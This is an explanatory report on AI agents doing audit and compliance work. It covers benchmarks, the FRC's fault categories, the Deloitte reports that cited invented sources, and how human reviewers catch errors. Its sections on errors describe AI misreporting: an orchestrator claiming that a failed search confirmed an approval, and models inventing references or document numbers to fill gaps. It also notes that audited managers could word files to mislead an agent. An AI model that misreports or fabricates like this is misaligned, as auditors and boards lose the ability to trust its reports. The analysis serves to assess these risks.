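Several features of the benchmark probably overstate how well agents would perform in practice. The invented records are tidier than many real ones, and the researchers did not mark the parts of workpapers affected by missing or inconsistent information. Real auditors spend much of their time on such gaps and inconsistencies. The marking schemes cover only part of each workpaper, so a workpaper that passes may contain errors elsewhere. The instructions also defined "account ID" because some models had misunderstood the term.

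The agents also had easier access to files than they would in many offices, because they could open and search them with text commands. Auditors often work in applications that only respond to a mouse and keyboard. In a small comparison on eight workpapers, GPT-6 Astra passed 50% when it used a desktop as a person would and 55% when it used text commands. The work took 283 minutes on the desktop and 65 minutes with commands.

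Other features may make the scores too low. The agents couldn't ask the client for a missing document, as an auditor would. They also worked in very simple software, and a firm could add tools or fixed steps for the procedures where agents often fail. Higher effort settings would probably raise some models' scores, as they did for GPT-6 Astra.

The most important missing figure is how often human auditors would pass. The researchers didn't report a human score because too few auditors completed the workpapers and their experience varied too much. We therefore don't know whether 69% is better or worse than a junior auditor's first draft. But a senior reviews a junior's draft before the firm issues it, so an agent's unreviewed workpaper should be compared with the reviewed version.

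The sample is also small. Because failures cluster by task, eight attempts at each of 45 tasks provide much less information than 360 separate tasks would. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for Opus 5.5 is about ten percentage points either way for new tasks of the same kind, and it may be larger for other industries.

Seven of the eight authors worked at Modus Audit, an audit software company that supported the research. The company has an interest in the conclusion that agents are fast and useful under professional supervision. However, the researchers have released the tasks and the marking code, so others can check the results. Developers may now also train models on the tasks, so future high scores will be less convincing.

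### Noticing a problem and pinning it down

Older research suggested that models were better at noticing an error than at establishing what it was. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on financial statements with planted errors, supplying the underlying transactions as well. Both models correctly classified every statement in the tests as faulty or correct. But when a statement contained a single error, GPT-4 found the wrong entry 74% of the time and cited the right accounting standard first only 26% of the time. It completed every step, including correcting the statement, in about 4% of cases. Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages are of historical interest only.

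*Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, shows a similar gap. It tested agents on several kinds of financial work, including 67 auditing cases from 50 company filings. US-listed companies attach a machine-readable tag to each figure they report, and the tags also show which figures should add up to which totals. The agent had to find a reported figure, then recalculate it from its components. A mismatch between the reported and recalculated figures may indicate an error in the accounts.

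The best combination, DeepSeek-V4-Pro running in the agent software Claude Code, got both values right in 54.73% of cases. It found the reported figure every time it gave a valid answer, but miscalculated the second value in about 40% of cases. Although the task is narrower than a workpaper and the answer is a number, agents may struggle to work out which components belong in the total. Peng and colleagues did not include the models at the top of the *FinancialAuditBench* table, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

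An agent's accuracy can depend heavily on the software around the model. With the older model DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy ranged from 16% to 47% depending on which of five agent programs controlled it. In the worst combination, 59% of the answers weren't in a valid form. A firm that changes its workflow software therefore needs to test the agent again, even if the model stays the same.

### Detecting fraud

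Most of these tasks involve errors that the documents reveal. Fraud is harder to detect because someone has tried to make the documents agree. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) built three tests from 84 US Securities and Exchange Commission enforcement cases. It tested eight language models, which received the material in prompts and, unlike agents, could not search for more evidence.

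One test gave eight models a company's financial evidence, including corrections, and management's explanation of its results, then asked whether the explanation was misleading. Five models got all 34 cases right, and the other three missed one each. However, management's explanation was misleading in every case, so a program that always answered "misleading" would also have scored 100%. The models' accounts of what had really driven the results shared little wording with the reference answers. Shared wording is a crude measure, since a correct account in different words also scores badly, but the result gives no reason to think the models understood the frauds.

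The results reversed when models saw only a passage from the company's own report. All 294 passages were misleading, but the best model, a version of Qwen, flagged only 24.5% of them, and GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1%.

I don't think this result shows that models are hopeless at detecting fraud, because the annotators who labelled the passages knew what investigators had later found. A human auditor who saw only a statement that sales grew because of strong demand might also accept it, not knowing that the company had booked the sales too early. The result does show the danger of asking an agent to assess management's explanations without giving it the records to test them against.

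Neither test included any honest companies, so neither measures how often an agent raises false alarms. An agent that flagged every company as dishonest would get full marks and be useless in practice.

In the last test, the models received a description of the misconduct and had to choose one of five categories. GPT-5.5 did best, with 52.2%. Choosing the most common category every time would have scored 37%.

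### Compliance work and internal audit

The measurements closest to compliance work concern money laundering. Banks use software to flag suspicious transactions, and compliance staff decide which alerts to investigate. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) compares several ways of automating this decision. One of its measures, the F1 score, combines the share of flagged cases that are truly suspicious with the share of suspicious cases that the system flags, and a perfect score is 1.

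A language model working from the alert alone scored 0.41, worse than conventional machine-learning methods. Access to relevant evidence raised the score to 0.59, and the full system, with additional checks, reached 0.62. A system with that score might, for example, miss 38% of suspicious cases, while 38% of its flags are false alarms. Such a system could help staff decide which alerts to read first, but its results would be a poor basis for closing alerts unread.

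*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a longer investigation, using 24 real cryptocurrency incidents with about 5 million transfer records. The agent started with a few known transfers from each incident and had to follow the money through other accounts, decide where to look next and submit a list of the transfers involved.

With GPT-6 Astra, 80.82% of the transfers on the agent's list belonged to the case, averaged over the 24 incidents. Its searches retrieved 84.73% of the relevant transfers, so it had no evidence for the other 15% or so. The final miss rate may be higher, because an agent can also retrieve a relevant transfer and leave it off the list. In the largest case, the theft from the exchange Bybit, models whose lists were similarly accurate differed substantially in how many of the relevant transfers they kept.

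These averages also cover very different cases. In one incident, 90% of the recorded transfers were relevant, so an agent could have submitted all of them and been 90% accurate. In another, only 0.7% were relevant. A compliance team looking for a few bad payments among thousands is much closer to the second case.

Tracing stolen cryptocurrency is a very different task from testing whether managers follow an approval policy. There appears to be no published benchmark for agents that test internal controls, whether for a compliance team or for internal audit. Peng and colleagues list compliance among the subjects they leave out. Firms may have tested such agents privately.

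The closest comparison for the payments test is probably the accounts payable work in *FinancialAuditBench*, where Opus 5.5 passed every check. That is encouraging, but those workpapers cover the amounts a company owes its suppliers, not who had authority to approve the payments. An internal auditor may have to interpret a badly drafted policy or decide whether an expired delegation letter still counts, and company policies vary much more than the rules of bookkeeping. An agent could also identify all three bad payments and still blame the wrong weakness in the payment system, and none of these benchmarks measures how often that happens.

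## How do false or unsupported statements get into a report?

A false statement in an audit report may have no source behind it, or it may cite a real document that doesn't establish it. A report can also mislead the board even if every sentence is true, because the agent left out something important. These faults look the same to an audit committee, but some are much harder to find than others.

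A fabricated statement relies on a source, quotation, figure or procedure that doesn't exist, so anyone who looks for it will discover the problem. An unsupported statement has a real source that doesn't support it, so a checker must read and understand the source to notice. Omissions are often the hardest to find because there is no sentence to check, and someone has to go back to evidence that the report never mentions.

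### Five kinds of deficient output

The FRC sorts faults in a language model's output into five kinds. The examples below use the payments test from the first section, in which 3 of 40 supplier payments lacked valid approval.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model invents information | The workpaper cites a letter raising the approver's limit for payment 7, but no such letter exists |
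| Omission | The model leaves out information that belongs in the output | The draft report doesn't mention payment 33, for which nobody could find an approval |
| Distortion | The model misrepresents the meaning, emphasis or implications of information | Accounts payable has no record of an approval, but the report describes the approval as "being located" |
| Faulty reasoning | The model draws an illogical or unsupported conclusion | The report blames the payment system for not enforcing limits, although nobody tested the system |
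| Inconsistency | The model contradicts itself without a good reason | The workpaper lists three exceptions, but the summary gives two |

Hallucinations are fabricated statements, while distortions and faulty reasoning usually produce unsupported ones. People often call all five faults "hallucinations", which can lead a firm to test for too few of them. A firm that only checked whether each cited letter existed would catch the invented letter for payment 7 but miss the other four faults.

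A reader can notice an inconsistency in a report without checking the evidence, but may not be able to tell which statement is wrong. A report whose figures all agree can still be false, because the agent may have repeated the same wrong figure throughout.

An unsupported conclusion can also arise after the agent has finished, when an auditor misreads its output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool correctly checks whether contracts contain leases and summarises the relevant sections. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the entire contracts and never looks for other obligations in them.

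### Filling a gap

The FRC points out that language models can't independently check their claims against the real world. A typical workpaper lists an approval reference beside each payment. If the agent finds no approval for payment 33, a reference may still be a very plausible way to complete the line, and the model can write a realistic document number whether or not the document exists.

Scoring can encourage models to guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would score an average of 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". If developers train or select models on such scores, they reward guessing.

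A penalty for wrong answers raises how confident a model must be before guessing improves its expected score. If a right answer earns one point, a blank earns none and a wrong answer loses one, the model should guess only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses nine points, the chance has to be above 90%. An auditor would want a rule closer to the second, because someone who sees a blank line will look for the approval, but may not look if the model has filled the line with an invented reference.

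A gap can also lead to an unsupported statement, as when agents in *FinancialAuditBench* filled one with real evidence from the wrong period.

### Errors between steps

The FRC warns that the orchestrator, the model that coordinates an agent's steps, may invent a conclusion and attribute it to another component. Suppose the agent needs to search the mailbox for the delegation letter supporting payment 19, but the connection fails. The orchestrator receives no result, yet writes that the mailbox search confirmed a valid delegation. The report describes a search that never took place, and a reader would have to check the log to find out.

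One component can also misinterpret another's output. A search tool might return "no issues" because it ran without a technical fault, and the orchestrator might treat this as confirmation that the payments passed.

During long runs, the software may repeatedly compress earlier material to fit the model's context window, and the FRC warns that this can alter the original goal. In the payments test, "check that someone with authority approved each payment" might become "check that each payment has an approval".

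Payments 7 and 19 would then pass, because somebody did approve them. The report would show one exception in 40 (2.5%) instead of three (7.5%). The agent would have checked for the wrong thing, even though every approval it cited would exist.

A small early mistake can also lead to larger ones. Suppose the software that reads a scanned policy misreads a department manager's £10,000 approval limit as £100,000. In the sample of 40, payment 7 would then pass. In a test of all 6,000 payments, the agent would accept every payment between £10,000 and £100,000 that a department manager had approved. The agent might also advise the company to lower the limit from £100,000, when it is actually £10,000.

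Information can lose its meaning even when each component works roughly as it should. For example, accounts payable writes that it has "no record of any approval" for payment 33. This becomes "approval not on file" in one summary, "incomplete paperwork" in the next, and "minor filing gaps" in the report. Each version is close to the one before, but the audit committee does not learn that money may have left the company without permission.

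### Bad instructions and bad evidence

People can cause errors before the agent starts. In another example from the FRC, an auditor asks a tool to assess controls one by one and then combine the results, but not to look for weaknesses that the controls share. The overall assessment may therefore be too favourable. A company may, for instance, require one manager to approve a payment and another to review the bank statement. Both controls could look sound on their own, even if the finance director can override both.

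Old information causes similar trouble. An auditor who uploads last year's memo as background may lead the agent to concentrate on last year's risks.

The organisation under audit also supplies much of the evidence. Its managers may decide which folders the agent can open, how to label the files and how to answer the agent's questions. They can leave out an inconvenient document or put a reassuring explanation beside a bad result. If a document contains a false claim and the agent repeats it accurately, the report will contain a false statement with a genuine citation. Tracing the citation won't reveal the problem, because the document does contain the claim.

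Human auditors have always faced this risk. But a manager who knows that an agent will read the files can word them to mislead it, and wording that works at one subsidiary may work at all of them. An honest mistake could also cause errors, such as leaving "current" in the file name of an out-of-date staff list.

### Right number, wrong thing

*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often agents attach a correct figure to the wrong thing. The researchers wrote 540 questions about 2,163 documents, nearly all filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The questions covered company accounts (120), executives' deferred pay (200) and investment managers' shareholdings (220).

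They tested three agents, each built on a different model. Every agent searched the documents, copied out the lines it needed, made any calculations and wrote a short report with citations. It had no access to the web or to the reference answers. Software then gave each figure three separate verdicts:

- **Value:** Do the digits match the cited document? If the agent calculated the figure, did it copy the inputs correctly and get the arithmetic right?
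- **Meaning**, which the researchers call binding: Does the number belong to the organisation, item, period, unit and scope that the agent gave?
- **Support:** Is the cited source authoritative and current, and does it back both the number and its meaning?

Asked how many shares in Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number appears in the filing, but it is the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares, about 11,000 times as many. The answer passed the value check but failed the other two.

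Most of the errors were of this type:

| Model | Figures scored | Value correct | Meaning correct | Supported | Right number, wrong thing | Share of failing figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 92.4% | 6.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 98.8% | 94.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 95.2% | 84.6% | 78.1% | 14.9% | 67.5% |

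The last column shows what share of the figures that failed any check had a correct value but the wrong meaning. This share includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs, so it somewhat overstates how often agents mislabelled a copied number. Without those calculations, the range across agents falls from 67.5–81.8% to 54–72%, still more than half for every agent.

A reader might notice an error of 11,000 times, but other errors were much less obvious. When asked how much of ExxonMobil's debt was due within a year, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered $4,892 million, which was only the long-term debt due in that period. The correct total was $4,955 million because it also included $63 million of bank loans. In another case, Claude Opus 5.5 misread a column of dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into $0.54 million.

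The agent could easily make the same mistake in the payments test. It could copy the £50,000 limit for division heads accurately from the policy but apply it to a department manager. Payment 7 would then pass, and searching the policy for "£50,000" wouldn't expose the error because the figure is there.

### Why the agents confused the figures

The agents did worst when they had to add up the holdings of a group of related investment managers. They got the meaning right for only 42% to 48% of the figures in these answers. The correct total depends on which managers' holdings count, and the rules for this are in the form's instructions, not beside the number. The agents often reported one manager's holding as the total. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 gave Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the total for the whole Prudential group, which held 28,526,203.

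These group questions made up 11% of the test but 44% of the errors in which the number was right and the meaning wrong. Without them, the rate of such errors falls to about 2.7% for Claude Opus 5.5, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 11.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An agent's overall error rate can therefore hide large differences between question types.

Company policies can cause similar errors. A department manager's £10,000 approval limit may apply to a whole order, even if the supplier sends three invoices for £6,000 each, but that rule might be in a definition 20 pages away from the limit itself. An agent that looks at the invoices one at a time would wrongly find that the manager could approve all three.

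In 37 cases, the agent's figure matched the reference answer only by luck, because the agent had taken it from the wrong place or misinterpreted it. For example, one agent answered a question about 2022 with a 50% limit from Apple's 2024 filing, and the limit happened to be the same in both years. An auditor should still treat such a statement as unsupported, because the agent would have given the same answer even if the limit had been different in 2022.

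Poor searches probably caused some of the errors. In a separate trial with standard search queries, the system found all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions. When evidence is missing, an agent can decline to answer or use the nearest number it has. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra declined to give about 17% and 18% of the requested items, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash declined 3%. It also made the most errors, perhaps because it guessed more often, but the three models differ in too many ways to be sure.

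### How common are invented figures?

Wholly invented numbers seem to have been rare in this experiment. About 2% of the scored figures failed the value check, and a financial analyst's review of a sample suggests that the true rate was well below 1%. However, the agents had to quote a line from a document before using its number, which makes inventing one harder than in a free-form report. The software also couldn't score 37% of the figures that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, or 21% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, mostly because it had no reference fact for the cited passage. The test covered only numbers, so it doesn't show how often agents invent quotations, documents or audit procedures.

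The answers were difficult to mark. Zhu and colleagues initially found that Claude Opus 5.5 got the meaning right 70.8% of the time. After they fixed faults in the scoring software, the same answers scored 93.8%. The analyst's later review found that the software still marked some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Across the three agents, the analyst judged that 88.0% of figures had the right meaning, slightly below the software's 90.6%. The results for group holdings are less certain because they cover only nine groups, and each agent answered each question once.

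The main result still holds. When 2026 models are given documents, they copy numbers well but are much less reliable about what those numbers refer to. A company that worries only about invented figures is overlooking the more common problem of real figures attributed to the wrong thing.

### Deloitte's assurance review in Australia

Invented sources have nevertheless appeared in expensive professional reports. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte, one of the Big Four accounting firms, for an independent assurance review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte delivered its final report on July 4, 2025.

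The report cited two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, according to a journalist's enquiry in DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a set of emails and letters released under freedom of information law. The report cited one of the books on five pages. Crawford had written a real book and some blog posts with similar titles, which made the false references plausible. An article attributed to another scholar, Carolyn Adams, also appeared not to exist.

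The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. Deloitte used it to justify principles for designing a modular computer system, but the journalist pointed out that the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare, so correcting the title would not have made it good evidence for those principles.

The most serious invention involved a court case. Emails in a second release, DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025), show that the report attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a federal judge's orders. The journalist found neither the quotation nor any paragraphs with those numbers. The report also misspelled the judge's name and gave a reference that belonged to an unrelated migration case.

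Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The *Australian Financial Review* raised them with the department and Deloitte on August 22, seven weeks after delivery. Three days before delivery, a department official had sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems. Nine were about broken links in the footnotes, and none were about whether the cited works existed.

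In a letter of September 2, which appears in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), Deloitte said its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own AI platform, after finishing the review but before issuing the report. The team used them to shorten an existing summary of the court case, and to complete and format the citations from a list of sources and draft citations that it supplied. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its investigation had confirmed that the AI tools caused errors in the citations. Staff had reviewed the output of MyAssist and corrected some errors but missed others.

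Deloitte didn't specify in the letter which tool caused which error, or whether the team's source list already contained mistakes. When the department later checked the footnotes, it also found errors of a kind that people make without AI: wrong dates, a report credited to the wrong parliamentary committee and two co-authors with their first names swapped.

MyAssist used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old models. A current model might invent fewer references, but errors could still enter a report the same way. Formatting footnotes looks like clerical work, and it came after the analysis was finished. A firm could test its audit agent thoroughly and still let a different tool add false sources when the footnotes are formatted.

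Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. DEWR replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to AI. DEWR had agreed to a separate AI tool for analysing computer code. It also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment, A$97,587.11. Deloitte refunded that amount, less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract, according to a press release from the Greens, a political party (*Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025). In an October 14 apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

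Deloitte had supplied a corrected report on September 26, after an independent review directed by its chief risk officer. Deloitte fixed the citations and the case summary, and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. It also added a disclosure about the code analysis tool, but didn't list any disclosure about the tools used for the citations among its changes. The department's web page for the report, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records another corrected version on February 3, 2026, with no explanation of what changed.

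Deloitte may be right that the findings didn't depend on the false sources, since much of the review concerned computer code and internal documents. But if a firm can replace a footnote without changing the sentence above it, the sentence probably wasn't based on the original source. Readers had taken those footnotes as evidence, and they can't judge from the corrections alone how well the other evidence supports the findings.

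### Deloitte's health staffing plan in Canada

Deloitte had a similar problem in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The government paid the firm nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health staffing plan, which the province published in May 2025. That November, a local news site found at least four citations to papers that do not exist or appear not to. This was a consulting report, not an audit, but its readers also had to trust that the sources supported the advice.

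The healthcare report covered in The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* cited a paper to support a claim that financial incentives for recruiting and keeping staff save money. Martha MacLeod, a supposed co-author of the paper, told The Independent that her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, named as an author of another paper, said that it didn't exist and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

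A third citation was for the unsurprising and possibly true claim that the pandemic had increased stress among respiratory therapists. Its link led to a real page in the right journal, but the article there was about something else and didn't support the claim. Checking only that the link worked would not have caught the error.

The journalists found these errors by searching for the papers and contacting their supposed authors. The province then told Deloitte to check its citations. Deloitte acknowledged that the four were incorrect, according to The Independent, but stood by its recommendations. The province later promised a strict review of AI use, CTV News reports.

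AI's role is less clear than in the Australian case. The report contained no disclosure of AI use when the news site examined it. Deloitte later said that AI hadn't written the report but had supported a small number of citations, according to *Deloitte Accused of Fake Citations in $1.6 Million Newfoundland Health Report*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. There appears to be no published account of which tool Deloitte used, what staff asked it to do or who checked the result.

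### The allegations against Delve

The accusations against Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, are more serious and remain disputed. Delve helps companies get SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor assesses how a service provider protects its customers' data. It also helps them get certified under ISO 27001, an international information security standard. Customers often ask for these documents before trusting a supplier with their data.

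In March 2026, an anonymous group called DeepDelver accused Delve of fabricating audit reports for hundreds of clients. In *Delve*, the first part of its published allegations, the group claims that the company supplied evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never took place. It also alleges that Delve in effect wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that the audit firms approved them without proper checks. The group describes itself as former customers who compared notes, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

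The group's main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to confidential draft reports. It claims that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. Similar wording proves little by itself, because auditors use standard text. Delve attributes the similarities to industry templates, according to Inc.

Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* recounts an allegation that draft reports contained test results and auditors' conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence. An auditor could in principle have done the tests later and changed the text. To find out whether that happened, an investigator would need to compare the drafts with the final reports and look for records of the tests.

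Delve has denied fabricating reports, and its chief executive called the allegations misleading. On March 28, a Delve employee gave the group internal screenshots and videos, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*. Several customers announced they were moving to competitors, and Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that backed it.

This case does not prove that AI agents fabricate evidence. Delve marketed its product as AI-powered, but DeepDelver alleges that the platform contained "little real automation or AI" and that customers had to choose between fake evidence and mostly manual work. If that is true, the false statements came from ordinary templates that people chose to use. The harm to readers would be the same if AI had produced them. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if the certifications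 are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

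## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Deloitte's staff reviewed an AI tool's output for the Australian report, corrected some errors and missed others. Audit firms nevertheless count on this kind of review. In 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, asked large firms about generative AI. Its *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) reports that firms investing in the technology said people still had to review its output. Some expected supervisors to be as diligent with AI-assisted work as with any other. How well this protects against errors depends partly on how well ordinary review works.

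### Audits that people performed and reviewed

PCAOB inspectors choose completed audits of US-listed companies, read parts of the workpapers and interview the auditors. By then senior auditors have reviewed the work and the firm has signed its opinion. The inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 20% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2024, down from 26% in 2023, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). Across all the firms they inspected, the rate fell from 46% to 39%.

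The Big Four's rate fell again in the 2025 inspections, as Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report:

| Inspection year | Deloitte | EY | KPMG | PwC | Big Four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 37% | 26% | 18% | 26% |
| 2024 | 14% | 28% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| 2025 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 9% | 8% |

In this count, a deficiency means that the firm signed its opinion without obtaining enough suitable evidence to support it, though the opinion may still have been right. Inspectors found three deficient audits at Deloitte in 2025 and classed none as having an incorrect opinion. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) records that, in one of these audits, the firm had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue. A reviewer could have read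 every completed workpaper without finding a false statement about those prices, because the problem was a missing test.

The percentages don't apply to audits in general, because the PCAOB selects most audits for their risk and concentrates on the difficult parts of each. Of the 64 Deloitte audits it examined in 2025, it chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random, while a team that studies emerging topics chose the other four. All of Deloitte's deficient audits in 2024 and 2025 came from the risk-based group, so inspectors found no deficient audits among the 24 chosen at random in those years. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Inspectors also read only part of each audit, and may miss deficiencies elsewhere.

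It's also unclear how much of the latest fall reflects better auditing. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) notes that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, not 8%. It suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient after the Securities and Exchange Commission replaced most of its board and cut its budget, but acknowledges that this is speculation. The Big Four's rate had been as low as 12% in 2020 before it more than doubled, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

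Review by experienced people leaves serious gaps in some audits, even when no AI is involved. But inspection results can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody counts the errors reviewers fix before signing. To measure that share, researchers have to plant errors and see which ones reviewers find.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. One of the clearest measurements of it comes from an experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

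When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Both groups would probably have rated most of these cases correctly without a suggestion. The AI was simulated and made frequent errors, so the effect may be larger or smaller with a real audit agent.

Auditors can also make the opposite mistake, giving advice less weight because a machine produced it. This tendency is called algorithm aversion, and *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) reports it among auditors judging a bank's estimate of its loan losses. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment. All 170 participants, who were senior associates at Big Four firms, read that their own firm's evidence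 contradicted the bank's estimate and that the bank might have overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some read that the evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others that it came from the firm's AI system.

When the bank had used detailed market data uniformly, auditors proposed an average correction of $19.8 million if the evidence came from people, but only $11.2 million if it came from the AI. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgment, the averages were $22.1 million with evidence from people and $19.9 million with evidence from the AI, which is not a statistically significant difference.

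This result is somewhat fragile because it depends on excluding 29 participants who misremembered a key feature of the case. When they were included, the bank's method no longer made a significant difference to how auditors treated the AI. Only 4% of the participants had ever worked with an AI system on an audit, so auditors may react differently now. In an experiment described by the Wisconsin School of Business, financial managers whose companies used AI gave more weight to an auditor's evidence if it came from AI. Aversion may therefore fade as people get used to the technology. Gies College of Business (2025) reports from a later study by Commerford and Jenny Ulla that trust can also depend on how a firm describes its tool, so trust does not necessarily reflect the tool's accuracy.

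Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both lead an audit reviewer to miss an exception. If the agent wrongly passes payment 19, a reviewer who trusts it too much may accept the pass. If the agent correctly flags payment 7 and the manager responds with a tidy explanation and a spreadsheet, a reviewer may side with the manager because the objection came from software.

### People reviewing AI drafts

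No published experiment appears to have tested whether auditors catch errors planted in an AI agent's workpapers. The closest recent test involved scientific research. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took a paper that an AI agent had written about its own work and inserted errors that misrepresented the results. Two groups of four reviewers had an hour to find them.

The first group had the paper and the agent's code, much as an auditor might have a draft report and a folder of files. They reported 21 problems, but only one matched a planted error. The second group also had the full record of the agent's work and an AI assistant to search it. They reported 33 problems, of which 14 matched planted errors. People in the first group found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, compared with 3.5 in the second.

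Eight reviewers is a small sample, and the researchers had built the assistant that did so well. The unmatched reports may include real faults in the paper as well as false alarms. Still, the first group's result gives little reason to expect a competent person to catch errors with only the report, the files and an hour.

Physicians did better in an experiment on AI-drafted messages to patients, but they still caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a higher catch rate for one conspicuous invention, a hospital discharge note that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the sixth was the least experienced. That is a single error, but it fits the distinction between fabricated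 and unsupported statements. Someone who knows the case may notice an invented treatment but miss a real figure for the wrong period.

People do correct AI drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often revised names, doses and test details. But a heavily edited draft can still contain a serious error, so the number of edits is a poor measure of review quality.

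Agents can also help people find more problems while making them less critical of the write-up. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people looked for weaknesses in generative AI systems, with and without help from agents. With help, they made more successful attacks, but they frequently accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with few changes. Some of those drafts may have been right, so this doesn't prove automation bias, but an audit firm should expect the same habit among its reviewers.

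### Why an agent's work is hard to review

Reviewers of human work rely on clues that an agent may not give. A junior auditor who doubts an approval might say so, or leave a half-finished sentence beside it. An agent can describe a guess and a verified fact in equally confident prose. An opinion article in Accounting Today, *The AI revolution in accounting is real. So is the new risk*, warns that an invented audit memo can look exactly like a real one. Fluent writing may increase automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

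Length is another problem, as it was with the agents' explanations in *FinancialAuditBench*. Even a complete record can be hard to use if the relevant facts are far apart. In one of Queen and colleagues' tests, an AI agent's report left out a warning that the same data had been used both to choose a model and to evaluate it. Three automated checkers missed the omission because the evidence, though in the files, was scattered across separate experiments. An auditor could have similar trouble with payment 19 if the approval, the delegation letter and the staff list were in three different folders.

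Omissions are a particular problem for automated reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. People may have this weakness to a lesser degree, because the physicians who reviewed patient messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most errors of both kinds.

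A simple count can catch some omissions. If 40 payments went into the test and the workpaper has 39 lines, something is missing. Counting won't help if the agent never opened a mailbox or never tested a control, as with the untested prices in the Deloitte audit.

When a machine does almost the whole job, an auditor who takes over at the last stage may be unable to spot a fundamental mistake made at the beginning. David Gartside, Grant Thornton's head of digital technology, therefore thinks a last-stage check isn't enough, ot.gr reports. He compares the danger to the complacency that people develop with partly automated driving.

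The comparison with a driver isn't exact, because a driver may have a second or two to react and an auditor can spend an afternoon going through the file. But the driver can see the road, while an auditor who reads only the finished workpaper sees just the evidence the agent selected, in the order the agent gave it. If the agent tested all 40 payments against last year's approval limits, the reviewer may check every comparison carefully and still miss that the limits are out of date.

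### Will juniors learn to review?

Auditors traditionally learn to review by first doing the work themselves. Someone who has matched hundreds of invoices can spot a strange one. The workpapers in *FinancialAuditBench* are junior work, so agents may take over the tasks that train future reviewers.

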